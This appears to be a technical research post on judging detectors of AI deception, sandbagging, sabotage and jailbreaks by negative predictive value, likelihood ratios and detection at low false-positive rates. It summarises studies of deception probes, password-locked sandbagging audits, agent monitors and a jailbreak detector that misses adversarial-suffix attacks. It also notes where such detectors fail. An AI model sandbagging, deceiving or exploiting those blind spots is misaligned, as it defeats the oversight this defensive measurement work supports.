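Calculating negative predictive value (NPV) requires the base rate and the detection rates at a particular threshold, and AUROC provides neither. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating medical image analysis, attributes the problem to AUROC's reliance on detection rates within the two true classes, which leaves out predictive values. This common explanation is correct, but it accounts only for the missing base rate. The ROC curve relies on the same two rates, yet a reader can calculate NPV at any point on it by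 adding the base rate. A paper that publishes its ROC curve, or even a single operating point, therefore lets readers calculate NPV for their own setting, while a paper that publishes only the area does not.

There is also a good reason to leave out the base rate. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* explains that most studies of diagnostic tests focus on TPR and FPR partly because predictive values vary with prevalence, which makes tests studied in different populations hard to compare. It also warns that TPR and FPR are constant only if disease status is the only thing that affects the test result. But this doesn't justify omitting the operating point, which is a property of the detector and its threshold.

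Even an AUROC of 1 doesn't determine negative predictive value (NPV). A probe could rank every deceptive answer above every honest one but have a threshold so high that it flags only a tenth of the deceptive answers. If half of all answers are deceptive, its NPV is then 0.53. A lower threshold could raise the NPV to 1.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose Detector A looks for a sign that appears in 80% of deceptive answers and never in honest ones. It flags every answer with the sign, so its FPR is 0 and its TPR is 0.8. Detector B looks for a sign that appears in 80% of honest answers and never in deceptive ones. It flags every answer without the sign, so its FPR is 0.2 and its TPR is 1.

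Each detector gives only two different scores, so its ROC curve has a single corner, joined by straight lines to the bottom left and top right. Powers gives the area under such a curve as:

AUROC = (TPR − FPR + 1) / 2

The AUROC is (0.8 − 0 + 1)/2 for Detector A and (1 − 0.2 + 1)/2 for Detector B, and both equal exactly 0.90. Counting pairs gives the same answer. With Detector A, 80% of the deceptive answers score higher than every honest answer and the other 20% tie with all of them, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.90.

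The next table compares them when half of the answers are deceptive. It also includes a detector whose scores follow bell curves of equal width, with a threshold that makes its two error rates equal.

| Detector | FPR | TPR | AUROC | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds a sign of deception | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B: finds a sign of honesty | 0.20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Equal bell curves | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

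Given 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers, Detector A passes 120 as clean, 20 of which are deceptive. Detector B passes only 80, all of them honest. An auditor who wants to rule out deception therefore needs Detector B. To prove that a particular answer is deceptive, she needs Detector A, because every answer it flags is deceptive, while one in six of the answers Detector B flags is honest.

A different base rate wouldn't change which detector suits which job. Detector A never flags an honest answer, so its PPV is always 1, and Detector B never misses a deceptive one, so its NPV is always 1.

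Lowering Detector A's threshold wouldn't raise its NPV either. Suppose it gave random low scores to the answers without the sign of deception, instead of giving them all the same low score. Its AUROC would still be 0.90. A lower threshold would flag equal fractions of the remaining deceptive and honest answers, so the mix among the unflagged answers would stay the same, and NPV would stay at 0.83 however many answers it flagged.

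The same problem arises with medical tests that predict who will develop a disease. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* shows three differently shaped ROC curves with the same AUROC, each corresponding to a test with different predictive characteristics.

### What AUROC does guarantee

AUROC does put a limit on the errors a detector can make. At every threshold:

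FPR × miss rate ≤ 1 − AUROC

At any threshold, every negative that the detector flags scores higher than every positive that it misses, so each such pair is in the wrong order. The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of negatives flagged, and the miss rate is the fraction of positives missed, so these pairs make up FPR × miss rate of all negative-positive pairs. 1 − AUROC also includes any other misordered pairs and half of any ties, so it is at least FPR × miss rate.

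In the nine-answer example from the first section, the probe's AUROC was 0.80. At a threshold of 0.35, it flagged three of the five honest answers and missed one of the four deceptive ones, so FPR × miss rate was 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, or three misordered pairs out of 20. The probe flagged both answers in the fourth misordered pair, the honest one at 0.7 and the deceptive one at 0.6.

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest TPR a detector can have at a given FPR, which is 1 − (1 − AUROC)/FPR, or zero if that is negative.

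| AUROC | Guaranteed TPR at FPR 1% | At FPR 5% | At FPR 10% | At FPR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

An AUROC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that a detector catches anything at an FPR below 1%. Suppose a lie-detection probe also gives high scores to fiction, so that 1% of honest answers, all of them short stories, score higher than every deceptive answer. The other 99% score lower than every deceptive answer. The probe's AUROC is exactly 0.99, but keeping the FPR below 1% requires a threshold higher than some of the short stories' scores. That threshold is also higher than every deceptive answer's score, so the probe catches no lies.

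Most detectors will do better than this worst case. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 would correspond to a TPR of about 0.83 at an FPR of 1%. But an evaluator can't tell from the AUROC whether the scores have this shape.

AUROC constrains NPV just as loosely. With an AUROC of 0.90, an FPR of 20% and half of the examples positive, the TPR can be anywhere from 0.50 to 1, so NPV can range from 0.62 to 1. Detector B is at the top of that range. The guidance paper *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly concludes that no AUROC is high enough to label a model useful, because AUROC does not account for the costs of errors.

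Chicco and Jurman derive the same limit geometrically, using the true negative rate (TNR), which is 1 − FPR. The largest possible area under an ROC curve through a given point is TNR + TPR − TNR × TPR, which equals 1 − FPR × miss rate. Every point on a curve with area α must therefore satisfy TNR + TPR − TNR × TPR ≥ α. Their equation 9 has "<" instead of "≥", even in the corrected version of the article.

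The nine-answer example shows that this is a misprint. At the threshold of 0.35, TNR is 0.40 and TPR is 0.75, so the left side is 0.85, but the printed equation would require it to be less than the AUROC of 0.80. Chicco and Jurman use the correct inequality sign a few lines later, when they apply the condition to an AUROC of π/4 (about 0.785), and in the table that follows. For a TNR of 0.35, the table gives a minimum TPR of 0.670, which matches (0.785 − 0.35)/0.65. The misprint doesn't affect their results, but anyone who copies equation 9 into code will get an upper limit where there should be a lower one.

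Chicco and Jurman call an AUROC above π/4 (about 0.785) "high" and conclude that a high AUROC guarantees a high value for at least one of TPR and TNR. They derive a minimum of 0.71 for the larger rate, but only for ROC curves that lie entirely on or outside a quarter circle. Without that condition, an AUROC of 0.785 guarantees only that the larger rate is at least 0.54 at any threshold.

### Chicco and Jurman's case against AUROC

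Chicco and Jurman want researchers to replace AUROC as the standard measure with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is calculated at one threshold. They object mainly that AUROC leaves out PPV and NPV, an omission they say can lead a researcher to mistake a poor classifier for a good one. They add that a single ROC point corresponds to many confusion matrices, as their two example matrices show.

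They also object, following earlier work by Lobo and colleagues, that AUROC includes the area where FPR is above 0.5 and TPR is below 0.5, where a classifier would be very poor. In their example, this square makes up 0.25 of an AUROC of 0.834, or 30%. This objection is weak because the square lies below the curve, so the classifier doesn't operate there at any threshold. Any detector whose TPR is at least 0.5 when its FPR is 0.5 gets the same 0.25, so the square can't affect a comparison between two such detectors. The stronger version of the objection is that AUROC gives half of its weight to FPRs above 0.5, and few people would accept such high FPRs in practice.

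Their evidence about predictive values comes partly from three sets of medical records. They trained random forests (classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees) to predict which patients survived, counting survivors as positives. They used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the results of 100 random splits.

For hepatitis C, AUROC was 0.781 and NPV was 0.981, but PPV was almost zero. For liver cancer, AUROC was 0.657, PPV was excellent, and NPV was close to zero. For chronic kidney disease, AUROC was 0.875, TPR and PPV were quite high, TNR was quite low, and Chicco and Jurman rated NPV as just sufficient.

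These results support the main complaint, because nobody could have inferred from AUROCs of 0.781 and 0.657 that one classifier's positive verdicts and the other's negative verdicts were nearly worthless. The base rate probably explains much of the contrast, since PPV tends to be low when positives are rare, and NPV when negatives are rare.

The low TNR for kidney disease may be due to the threshold, because Chicco and Jurman calculated every measure except AUROC at their usual threshold of 0.5. If the scores had followed bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.875 could have reached a TPR and a TNR of about 0.79 each at a better threshold. The researchers couldn't have learned from the AUROC that 0.5 was a bad choice, but a bad result at 0.5 doesn't show that the AUROC overstated how well the classifier ranked patients.

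The rest of the evidence is a simulation. Chicco and Jurman used three sets of ten labels, with three, five and seven positives. For each set, they drew ten random scores between 0 and 1 and calculated AUROC, along with PPV and NPV at a threshold of 0.5, and repeated this 10,000 times. Their plots showed that AUROC could be low or high when PPV or NPV was exactly 0 or 1. They took this as confirmation that AUROC is "completely uninformative" about both.

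This simulation can't support such a strong conclusion. The scores were random, so every simulated detector was useless and had a true AUROC of 0.5. The differences between their measured AUROCs were sampling noise, with a standard error of about 0.19 for five positives and five negatives. About 40 of the 10,000 draws would have had a perfect AUROC by chance.

The extreme predictive values also resulted from the small sample. With three positives, a useless detector has a one in eight chance of scoring all three above 0.5, and NPV is then 1 unless it also flags every negative. Chicco and Jurman described a common trend between AUROC and both predictive values in these plots, which is hard to reconcile with "completely uninformative". The plots show how loosely three noisy estimates from ten examples agree. The two detectors with an AUROC of exactly 0.90 are better evidence, because the comparison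 has no noise.

### Can PPV and NPV both be low?

Chicco and Jurman claim that a classifier with an AUROC of 0.9 might have a PPV of only 0.12 and an NPV of only 0.3, but they give no data for this case. We can test the claim by working out how PPV and NPV are related.

Let q be the share of all examples that the detector flags, which is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR. PPV is then b × TPR / q, and 1 − NPV, the share of positives among the unflagged examples, is b × (1 − TPR) / (1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives b × (TPR − q) / [q(1 − q)]. Since TPR − q equals (1 − b) × (TPR − FPR), the result is:

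PPV + NPV − 1 = (TPR − FPR) × b(1 − b) / [q(1 − q)]

Powers calls the left side markedness and TPR − FPR informedness, and notes that they always have the same sign. The formula holds in the nine-answer example. At the threshold of 0.35, PPV was 0.50 and NPV was 0.67, so the left side is 0.167. On the right side, TPR − FPR is 0.15, b is 4/9 and q is 6/9, which also gives 0.167.

If a detector is better than chance at its threshold (its TPR is higher than its FPR), its PPV and NPV add up to more than 1. A PPV of 0.12 would then require an NPV above 0.88. In Chicco and Jurman's case the two add up to only 0.42, so the classifier flags negatives at a higher rate than positives. Reversing every verdict would raise PPV to 0.70 and NPV to 0.88.

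Could such a classifier have an AUROC of 0.90? It could, as the following counts show.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 1,365 | 585 | 1,950 |
| Total | 1,371 | 629 | 2,000 |

The detector flags 50 cases, of which 6 are true positives, so its PPV is 0.12. Of the 1,950 cases it doesn't flag, 585 are true negatives, so its NPV is 0.30. Its false positive rate is 44/629 and its miss rate is 1,365/1,371. The highest AUROC possible with these rates is 1 minus their product, which is about 0.07. The AUROC can therefore be as high as 0.93, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can have an NPV of only 0.30.

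But this pair of values is possible only at an extreme threshold. With an AUROC of 0.90, the limit on FPR × miss rate and the two predictive values together imply that the classifier must flag either less than about 4% of all examples or more than about 98% of them. Chicco and Jurman's example is therefore possible, but it describes a classifier with a badly placed threshold, whereas a good classifier can have a low PPV or a low NPV on its own because of the base rate.

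### A jailbreak detector that did worse than clearing everything

A detector can have a high AUROC and still do worse than chance at the threshold its developers would use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several jailbreak detectors at low FPRs and found this with MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representations in a language model with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, a family of jailbreaks that attach an adversarial suffix (a string of text chosen to get past the model's safety training) to a harmful request.

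The researchers set the threshold on prompts from real users, aiming for an FPR of 5%. On a separate set of 500 benign prompts, MTK flagged 16, an FPR of 3.2%. It flagged one of the 500 SAA jailbreak prompts, a TPR of 0.2%, so a benign prompt was 16 times as likely as one of these jailbreaks to be flagged.

Suppose a company used this threshold on 100,000 prompts, of which 1% were SAA jailbreaks.

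| | Jailbreak | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 | 3,168 | 3,170 |
| Not flagged | 998 | 95,832 | 96,830 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

NPV is 95,832/96,830, or about 98.97%. If the company had no detector and cleared every prompt, 99% of the cleared prompts would be benign. A prompt that MTK cleared was slightly more likely to be a jailbreak than a prompt chosen at random, because MTK flagged a larger share of the benign prompts than of the jailbreaks. Whatever the base rate, NPV is lower than it would be if the detector cleared everything whenever TPR is below FPR.

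The PPV is about 0.06%, so PPV and NPV add up to less than 1, as the formula implies. About one in 1,600 of the prompts that MTK flagged was an SAA jailbreak, compared with about one in 97 of the prompts it passed.

This is compatible with an AUROC of 0.918 because SAA prompts tended to score above most benign prompts but below the threshold. On average, an SAA prompt outscored 91.8% of benign prompts. The threshold had to be higher than 96.8% of benign scores to keep false positives down, and nearly all the SAA prompts scored below it. Under the limit on FPR × miss rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.918 can miss every attack at any FPR up to 8.2%.

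Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The exact 95% interval is almost 0 to 1.1% for TPR and 1.8% to 5.2% for FPR, so the two don't overlap. These intervals are valid only if the prompts are independent, but the SAA prompts all share one underlying request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built another set with 850 different requests, and MTK's TPR on it was still only 0.7%.

SAA was MTK's worst family on this model, and the NPV calculation assumes that every jailbreak belongs to it. MTK's TPR at the same threshold averaged 0.742 across all twelve families in the study. If the jailbreaks were an even mix of those families, NPV at a 1% base rate would be about 99.73%, better than clearing everything. But attackers choose their jailbreaks, and one who knew that MTK was weakest on SAA would have little reason to use the other eleven families.

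## What a negative verdict is worth: base rates and missed cases

At a base rate of 1%, MTK's NPV is 98.97%, slightly below the 99% we would get by clearing every prompt. NPV is hard to judge without that comparison because it depends so heavily on how common the behaviour is. The next table shows one operating point, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, at different base rates.

| Base rate | PPV | NPV | NPV from clearing everything (1 − base rate) | Missed cases per million examples |
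|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 200 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 99.8% | 99% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 47% | 97.6% | 90% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 89% | 81.8% | 50% | 100,000 |
| 90% | 98.6% | 33.3% | 10% | 180,000 |

The detector is equally good in every row. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, an answer it clears is almost certainly honest, but if nine in ten are deceptive, an answer it clears is probably deceptive.

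The fourth column gives the NPV of a detector whose verdicts carry no information. Hughes (2020) explains in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* that a test whose TPR equals its FPR leaves the probability of disease unchanged, whichever verdict it gives. Its NPV is therefore 1 − base rate, so almost any detector has a high NPV when the behaviour is rare. An NPV is evidence of a detector's skill only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline. In the table, the difference is 32 percentage points at a base rate of 50% but less than a tenth of a point at 0.1%.

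### The negative likelihood ratio

Percentages close to 100 are awkward to compare. The step from 99.9% to 99.98% looks trivial, although it means that the chance of an unflagged answer being deceptive has fallen by more than three quarters. The negative likelihood ratio (LR−) shows this more clearly:

LR− = miss rate / (1 − FPR)

The negative likelihood ratio, LR−, is the fraction of positives that the detector labels negative divided by the fraction of negatives that it labels negative. At the operating point in the table, LR− is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. A negative verdict multiplies the odds that the behaviour is present (the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent) by LR−.

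Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is sandbagging, and a detector with this operating point clears it. Her prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 0.222 gives posterior odds of 0.095, which convert to a 0.095/1.095, or 8.7%, probability of sandbagging. The NPV is 91.3%, compared with the 70% chance of honesty she gave the model before the test.

An LR− of 1 means a negative verdict carries no information, and an LR− of 0 means the detector never misses a positive. MTK's ratio for SAA jailbreaks was 0.998/0.968, or 1.03, so the odds of an attack were slightly higher after a negative verdict than before it. Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.90, but their ratios are 0.20 and 0.

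LR− doesn't depend on the base rate, so the detector with the lower LR− has the higher NPV at every base rate. Likewise, the detector with the higher LR+ always has the higher PPV. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated citations, calculated that if 2% of citations were fabricated, GPT-5.1 would have a PPV of 4.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have a PPV of 9.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have the higher PPV at other base rates too, although both figures would change.

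An auditor can also work backwards from the NPV she needs. If the prior is 30% and she needs an NPV of 95%, the LR− must be at most (0.05/0.95)/(0.30/0.70), or 0.123. With an FPR of 0.10, this requires a TPR of at least 0.89, so the detector in the table isn't good enough. On the ROC graph, the operating points that just meet her requirement form a straight line through the top right corner, and those above the line exceed it. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* shows how to mark such PPV and NPV requirements in ROC space, which lets test developers take the base rate into account early.

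### Counting the missed cases

NPV and LR− describe the average unflagged example, but they don't show how many positives the detector misses. The evaluator can calculate the number missed per million examples by multiplying the base rate by the miss rate and then by one million. At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector in the table misses 200 of the 1,000 deceptive answers in every million, despite its NPV of 99.98%.

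The number of missed cases can change a lot while NPV stays the same. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors estimated the probability of sabotage in 55 sabotaged and 49 benign research assignments. The results at three thresholds give the following figures for a base rate of 1%.

| Auditors flag at | TPR | FPR | LR− | NPV | Missed per million |
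|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99.31% | 1,800 |
| 50% or more | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 99.30% | 4,500 |
| 70% or more | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 99.02% | 7,800 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% prevents 60% of the misses but hardly changes NPV, because the auditors also clear about 60% fewer benign assignments. It also raises false alarms from about 343,000 to 727,000 per million assignments. The change makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust one cleared assignment, but it matters to someone responsible for all the sabotage that gets through. These rates are rough because they come from about 50 assignments of each kind. The paper also warns that auditors might behave differently if they expected sabotage to be rare.

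*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports almost the same quantity, the share of all responses that are deceptive and unflagged, and calls it the "undetected deception rate". This measure suits an experiment that trains models using a lie detector, because training can change the base rate. But a low rate may mean that the model has become more honest or that the detector catches more of its lies, and a reader needs the miss rate to tell which. To get NPV, the reader also needs the share of responses that the detector left unflagged. NPV is 1 minus the ratio of the undetected deception rate to that share.

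The number of missed cases matters most when a single miss could be disastrous. If one request in 10,000 is for help with a biological weapon, the detector in the first table has an NPV of 99.998%, yet it misses 20 of the 100 dangerous requests in every million.

### Clearing a whole model

NPV matters most when the prior is substantial, as it often is when an auditor examines a whole model. She may be investigating because the model has already behaved suspiciously, and the company may release the model if she finds nothing. With a prior of 50%, a negative verdict from the detector in the first table would still leave an 18% chance that the model has the behaviour.

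A second detector can help. If it has the same LR− of 0.22 and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, two negative verdicts reduce a 30% prior to 2.1%. But if both detectors miss the same kind of sandbagging, the second verdict adds almost no information. Running one probe on thousands of a model's answers has the same problem, because the probe may miss all of them for the same reason.

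*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a test of such whole-model verdicts. A red team built five models, some that sandbagged and some that were harmless decoys, and a blue team had to tell them apart. According to a summary by two members of the project, Jordan and Joseph, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly using black-box methods and deception probes, and two once it was allowed to fine-tune the models. Coin tosses would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so five models can't show that the methods were worse than guessing. The totals also combine misses with false alarms, so they don't give an LR−. Still, the result gives a developer little reason to trust a negative verdict from the same methods.

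### Correcting for the class mix of the test set

Evaluators often make half of a test set positive. This is a sensible way to measure TPR and FPR, but they must recalculate NPV for any other setting, using those rates and a stated base rate for that setting.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how large the error can be when PPV is treated as a fixed property of a detector. One detector had a PPV of 1.00 on a pool that was all positive, 0.91 on a pool that was 82% positive, and 0.183 on a pool that was 10.5% positive. Averaging the first two values would have predicted 0.955 for the third pool. Recalculating from the rates gave 0.177, an error of about 3%, but this calculation used the third pool's own TPR and base rate, which an evaluator may not have before deployment.

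NPV moves in the opposite direction. The published figures imply a TPR of about 0.67 and an FPR of 0.36, so NPV would be about 0.30 on the second pool and 0.94 on the third. Applying an NPV from a test set full of positives to a setting with few makes the detector look worse than it is. The reverse is dangerous, because an auditor who relies on an NPV measured on ordinary traffic will put too much trust in a negative verdict on a model she already suspects.

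A reader who knows the test set's class mix can convert a published NPV to a new base rate without knowing TPR or FPR. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* gives a conversion formula, which is simplest in terms of odds. The reader takes the odds that an unflagged test example is positive, divides by the prior odds in the test set, and multiplies by the prior odds in the new setting. With an NPV of 81.8% on a balanced test set, the odds are 0.222 and the test set's prior odds are 1. At a base rate of 1%, the new prior odds are 1/99, so the converted odds are 0.00224 and the NPV is 99.8%, as in the first table.

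Both rates must also refer to the same kind of example. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe for falsification by AI agents caught 56.8% of positive trajectories (complete runs of an agent) at an FPR of 2% on neutral turns. A trajectory contains many turns, so we can't combine these rates into an NPV. If neutral trajectories had 20 turns each and false alarms were independent, the probe would flag about a third of neutral trajectories. LR− would then be 0.65, whereas treating the 2% as a rate per trajectory would give 0.44.

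AI safety evaluations rarely seem to report NPV or its complement, the false omission rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor other models for misbehaviour, uses the miss rate and the false alarm rate, so a reader who supplies a base rate can calculate NPV. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from an agent's early steps that it will do something unethical, and scores them mainly by F1. F1 ignores true negatives, so a reader can't recover NPV from it. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, had an F1 of 0.667 in all five domains. A monitor that flags everything, and so never gives a negative verdict, gets the same score when half the cases are positive.

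### When the detector has caught every positive

A detector that catches all 20 positives in a test set has a measured miss rate of zero and therefore a measured NPV of 100%, whatever the base rate. But if the true miss rate were m, the chance of catching all n positives would be (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, a one-sided 95% bound:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

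The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 20 positives, it gives a bound of 15%, compared with the exact bound of 13.9%. The following table shows how this affects NPV, assuming a base rate of 50% and an FPR of 5%.

| Positives tested, all caught | Miss rate could be as high as | NPV could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 87.2% |
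| 50 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Adding negatives to the test set would make the FPR estimate more precise but would barely improve these lower limits. The rule also assumes that the positives are independent, so 300 transcripts from a few scenarios provide far less information than 300 independent ones.

The rule also applies to false positives. When the auditors in the sabotage study had to be at least 90% confident, they flagged two sabotaged assignments and no benign ones, so the measured PPV was 100%. But with only 49 benign assignments, the true FPR could be as high as 5.9%, and at a base rate of 1% the PPV could be as low as 0.6%. The study sensibly does not predict a PPV from that threshold.

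### When nobody knows the base rate

Nobody knows how often AI models deceive their users in ways that leave no other trace. An evaluator could label a random sample of real answers, but finding no deception in 300 of them would only show that the base rate is probably below 1%. She could also work backwards from the share of answers that the detector flags, q:

b = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector with the TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10 from the first table flags 11% of answers, the estimated base rate is 1.4%. If the true FPR were 0.09, the estimate would be 2.8%, so it is sensitive to small errors in the FPR when the behaviour is rare.

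It is usually better to report NPV over a range of priors. The same detector's NPV falls from 98.8% at a prior of 5% to 81.8% at a prior of 50%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates. Its example has 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of benign interactions through. Precision is 47.6% at a base rate of 1% and 8.3% at 0.1%. The paper's table implies that 100 attacks get through in the first case and 10 in the second. The paper suggests improving precision by checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are more common, but this would also lower the NPV of each check.

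Hughes describes a graph for this purpose called a leaf plot. For one fixed operating point, it plots PPV and 1 − NPV against every possible base rate. The gap between the two curves shows how much more likely a case is to be positive after a positive verdict than after a negative one. The curves meet at base rates of 0 and 1, where the answer is already certain. Each row of the first table is one vertical slice through such a plot.

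The predictive ROC curve, which Shiu and Gatsonis introduced in 2008, fixes the base rate and varies the threshold. It plots PPV on the vertical axis and 1 − NPV on the horizontal, so a perfect detector would reach the top left corner. An evaluator can calculate it from an ordinary ROC curve by choosing a base rate and converting each point.

If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold always raises PPV and lowers NPV. With unequal widths, raising the threshold can raise both. Suppose honest answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while deceptive answers' scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Raising the threshold from −1 to 0 lowers TPR from 0.93 to 0.84, but it improves PPV and also improves NPV, because LR− falls from 0.42 to 0.32. NPV is worse at −1 because the deceptive scores are so spread out that they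 make up a disproportionate share of the very lowest scores, which are most of what that threshold clears.

Shiu and Gatsonis also suggest choosing the threshold that minimizes (1 − PPV) + (1 − NPV), but their own example shows that this threshold can miss most cases. They used PET scans of 308 women with breast cancer to predict whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes under the arm. The best threshold by this rule had a PPV of 0.990 and an NPV of 0.674. Hughes calculates that its TPR was only 0.109, so it missed 89% of the women whose cancer had spread. Judging by these figures, the cancer had spread in about 35% of the women, so a doctor who cleared everyone would have achieved an NPV of 0.65. Shiu and Gatsonis allow the rule to penalize lost NPV more heavily, and anyone using it to clear patients or models would need to do so.

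Unlike AUROC, the area under a predictive ROC curve has no known interpretation as a probability. Hughes also notes that researchers have rarely used these curves. Most readers will find NPV at two or three base rates easier to understand.

### When real positives are harder to catch

These calculations all assume that TPR will be the same in deployment as in the test. It is easy to correct for a different base rate, but not for positives that differ in kind from those in the test. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) points out, for detectors of bad arguments, that a rate measured on constructed examples depends on the method that generated them as well as on the detector. If the detector in the first table caught only 40% of real cases, its LR− would be 0.67, and a negative verdict would reduce a 30% prior to 22% instead of 8.7%.

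The drop can be much larger. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested sandbagging detectors that classify a model's text. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% (95% interval 0 to 8%) when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. A TPR of 2% means an LR− of at least 0.98 whatever the FPR, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from a negative verdict.

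Anthropic reports a smaller drop on its Alignment Science Blog. Its researchers collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, LR− at an FPR of 10% would rise from 0.16 to between 0.70 and 0.78. For a model with a 30% prior probability of lying, a negative verdict would then lower that probability only to between 23% and 25%, compared with 6.6% for familiar kinds of lie.

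A more basic problem is that evaluators may have no real positives to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Many test sets tell a model to play a character with a reason to lie. In one example from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. A detector's TPR on such answers may be a poor guide to its TPR on a model that means to deceive someone.

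Some of these labelling problems bias NPV downwards. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it so hard to persuade otherwise that they think the prompt changed its belief. An evaluator who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would count a detector's correct negative as a miss, which would make TPR and NPV too low. Smith and colleagues also point out that a detector might catch strategic deception perfectly and still miss the simpler, reflexive kind.

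Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are more likely to overstate the detector's performance, because deceptive answers are labeled honest unless the model states its intention. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers and states its intention in 60 of them. If a detector catches 54 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40, the evaluator will measure a TPR of 0.90 when the true figure is 0.64. With an FPR of 5% and a 30% prior of deception, she would calculate an NPV of 95.7%, but the true NPV would be 86.0%.

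Hollinsworth and colleagues labeled lies without relying on written reasoning. They asked models multiple-choice exam questions to find out what the models believed, then pressured them to change their answers. From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, one of their probes separated the lies from the honest answers almost perfectly. This is good evidence that probes can catch some lies that a model doesn't put into words. However, a score based on the model's own report of whether it had lied did almost as well, so these may be lies that a model readily admits. Smith and colleagues expect more capable models to hide their deception better. They would also want to know whether the pressure had changed what the model believed.

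The sandbagging audit has a similar limitation. Its models were password-locked, meaning they performed well only when the prompt contained a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that it may be easier to elicit full performance from these models than from a model that sandbags as a result of its own reasoning.

An evaluator can't measure TPR on positives she doesn't have, but she can calculate how far TPR could fall before her conclusion no longer held. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10 in testing, and an evaluator with a 30% prior needs an NPV of 95%. The test results give an NPV of 97.7%, and keeping it at 95% or above requires a TPR of at least 0.89. A fall of just over six percentage points would therefore undermine the verdict, and Lin and colleagues saw a fall of 87 points.

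## Measuring detection at a low false-positive rate

Most traffic that a deployed filter screens is harmless, so even a low FPR produces many false alarms. With a million harmless requests a day, an FPR of 10% means 100,000 false alarms, and 1% means 10,000. A company whose staff can review only 1,000 false alarms a day must keep the FPR at or below 0.1%.

AUROC reveals little about how a detector performs at low FPRs. It averages TPR over all FPRs with equal weight, so FPRs below 1% get 1% of the weight and FPRs below 0.1% get 0.1%. If two detectors differ only at FPRs below 1%, where one catches every attack and the other catches none, their AUROCs differ by only 0.01.

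The usual remedy is to choose an FPR that the user can tolerate, called the FPR budget, and report the TPR at that FPR. To measure TPR at 1% FPR, an evaluator sets the threshold so that 1% of the negatives score above it, then calculates the fraction of positives that score above it.

### The argument from privacy attacks

Computer security researchers often design detectors around a low FPR. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that privacy researchers should do the same. The paper studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular example, such as a patient's record, was in a model's training data. The positives are the examples in the training data, which are called members.

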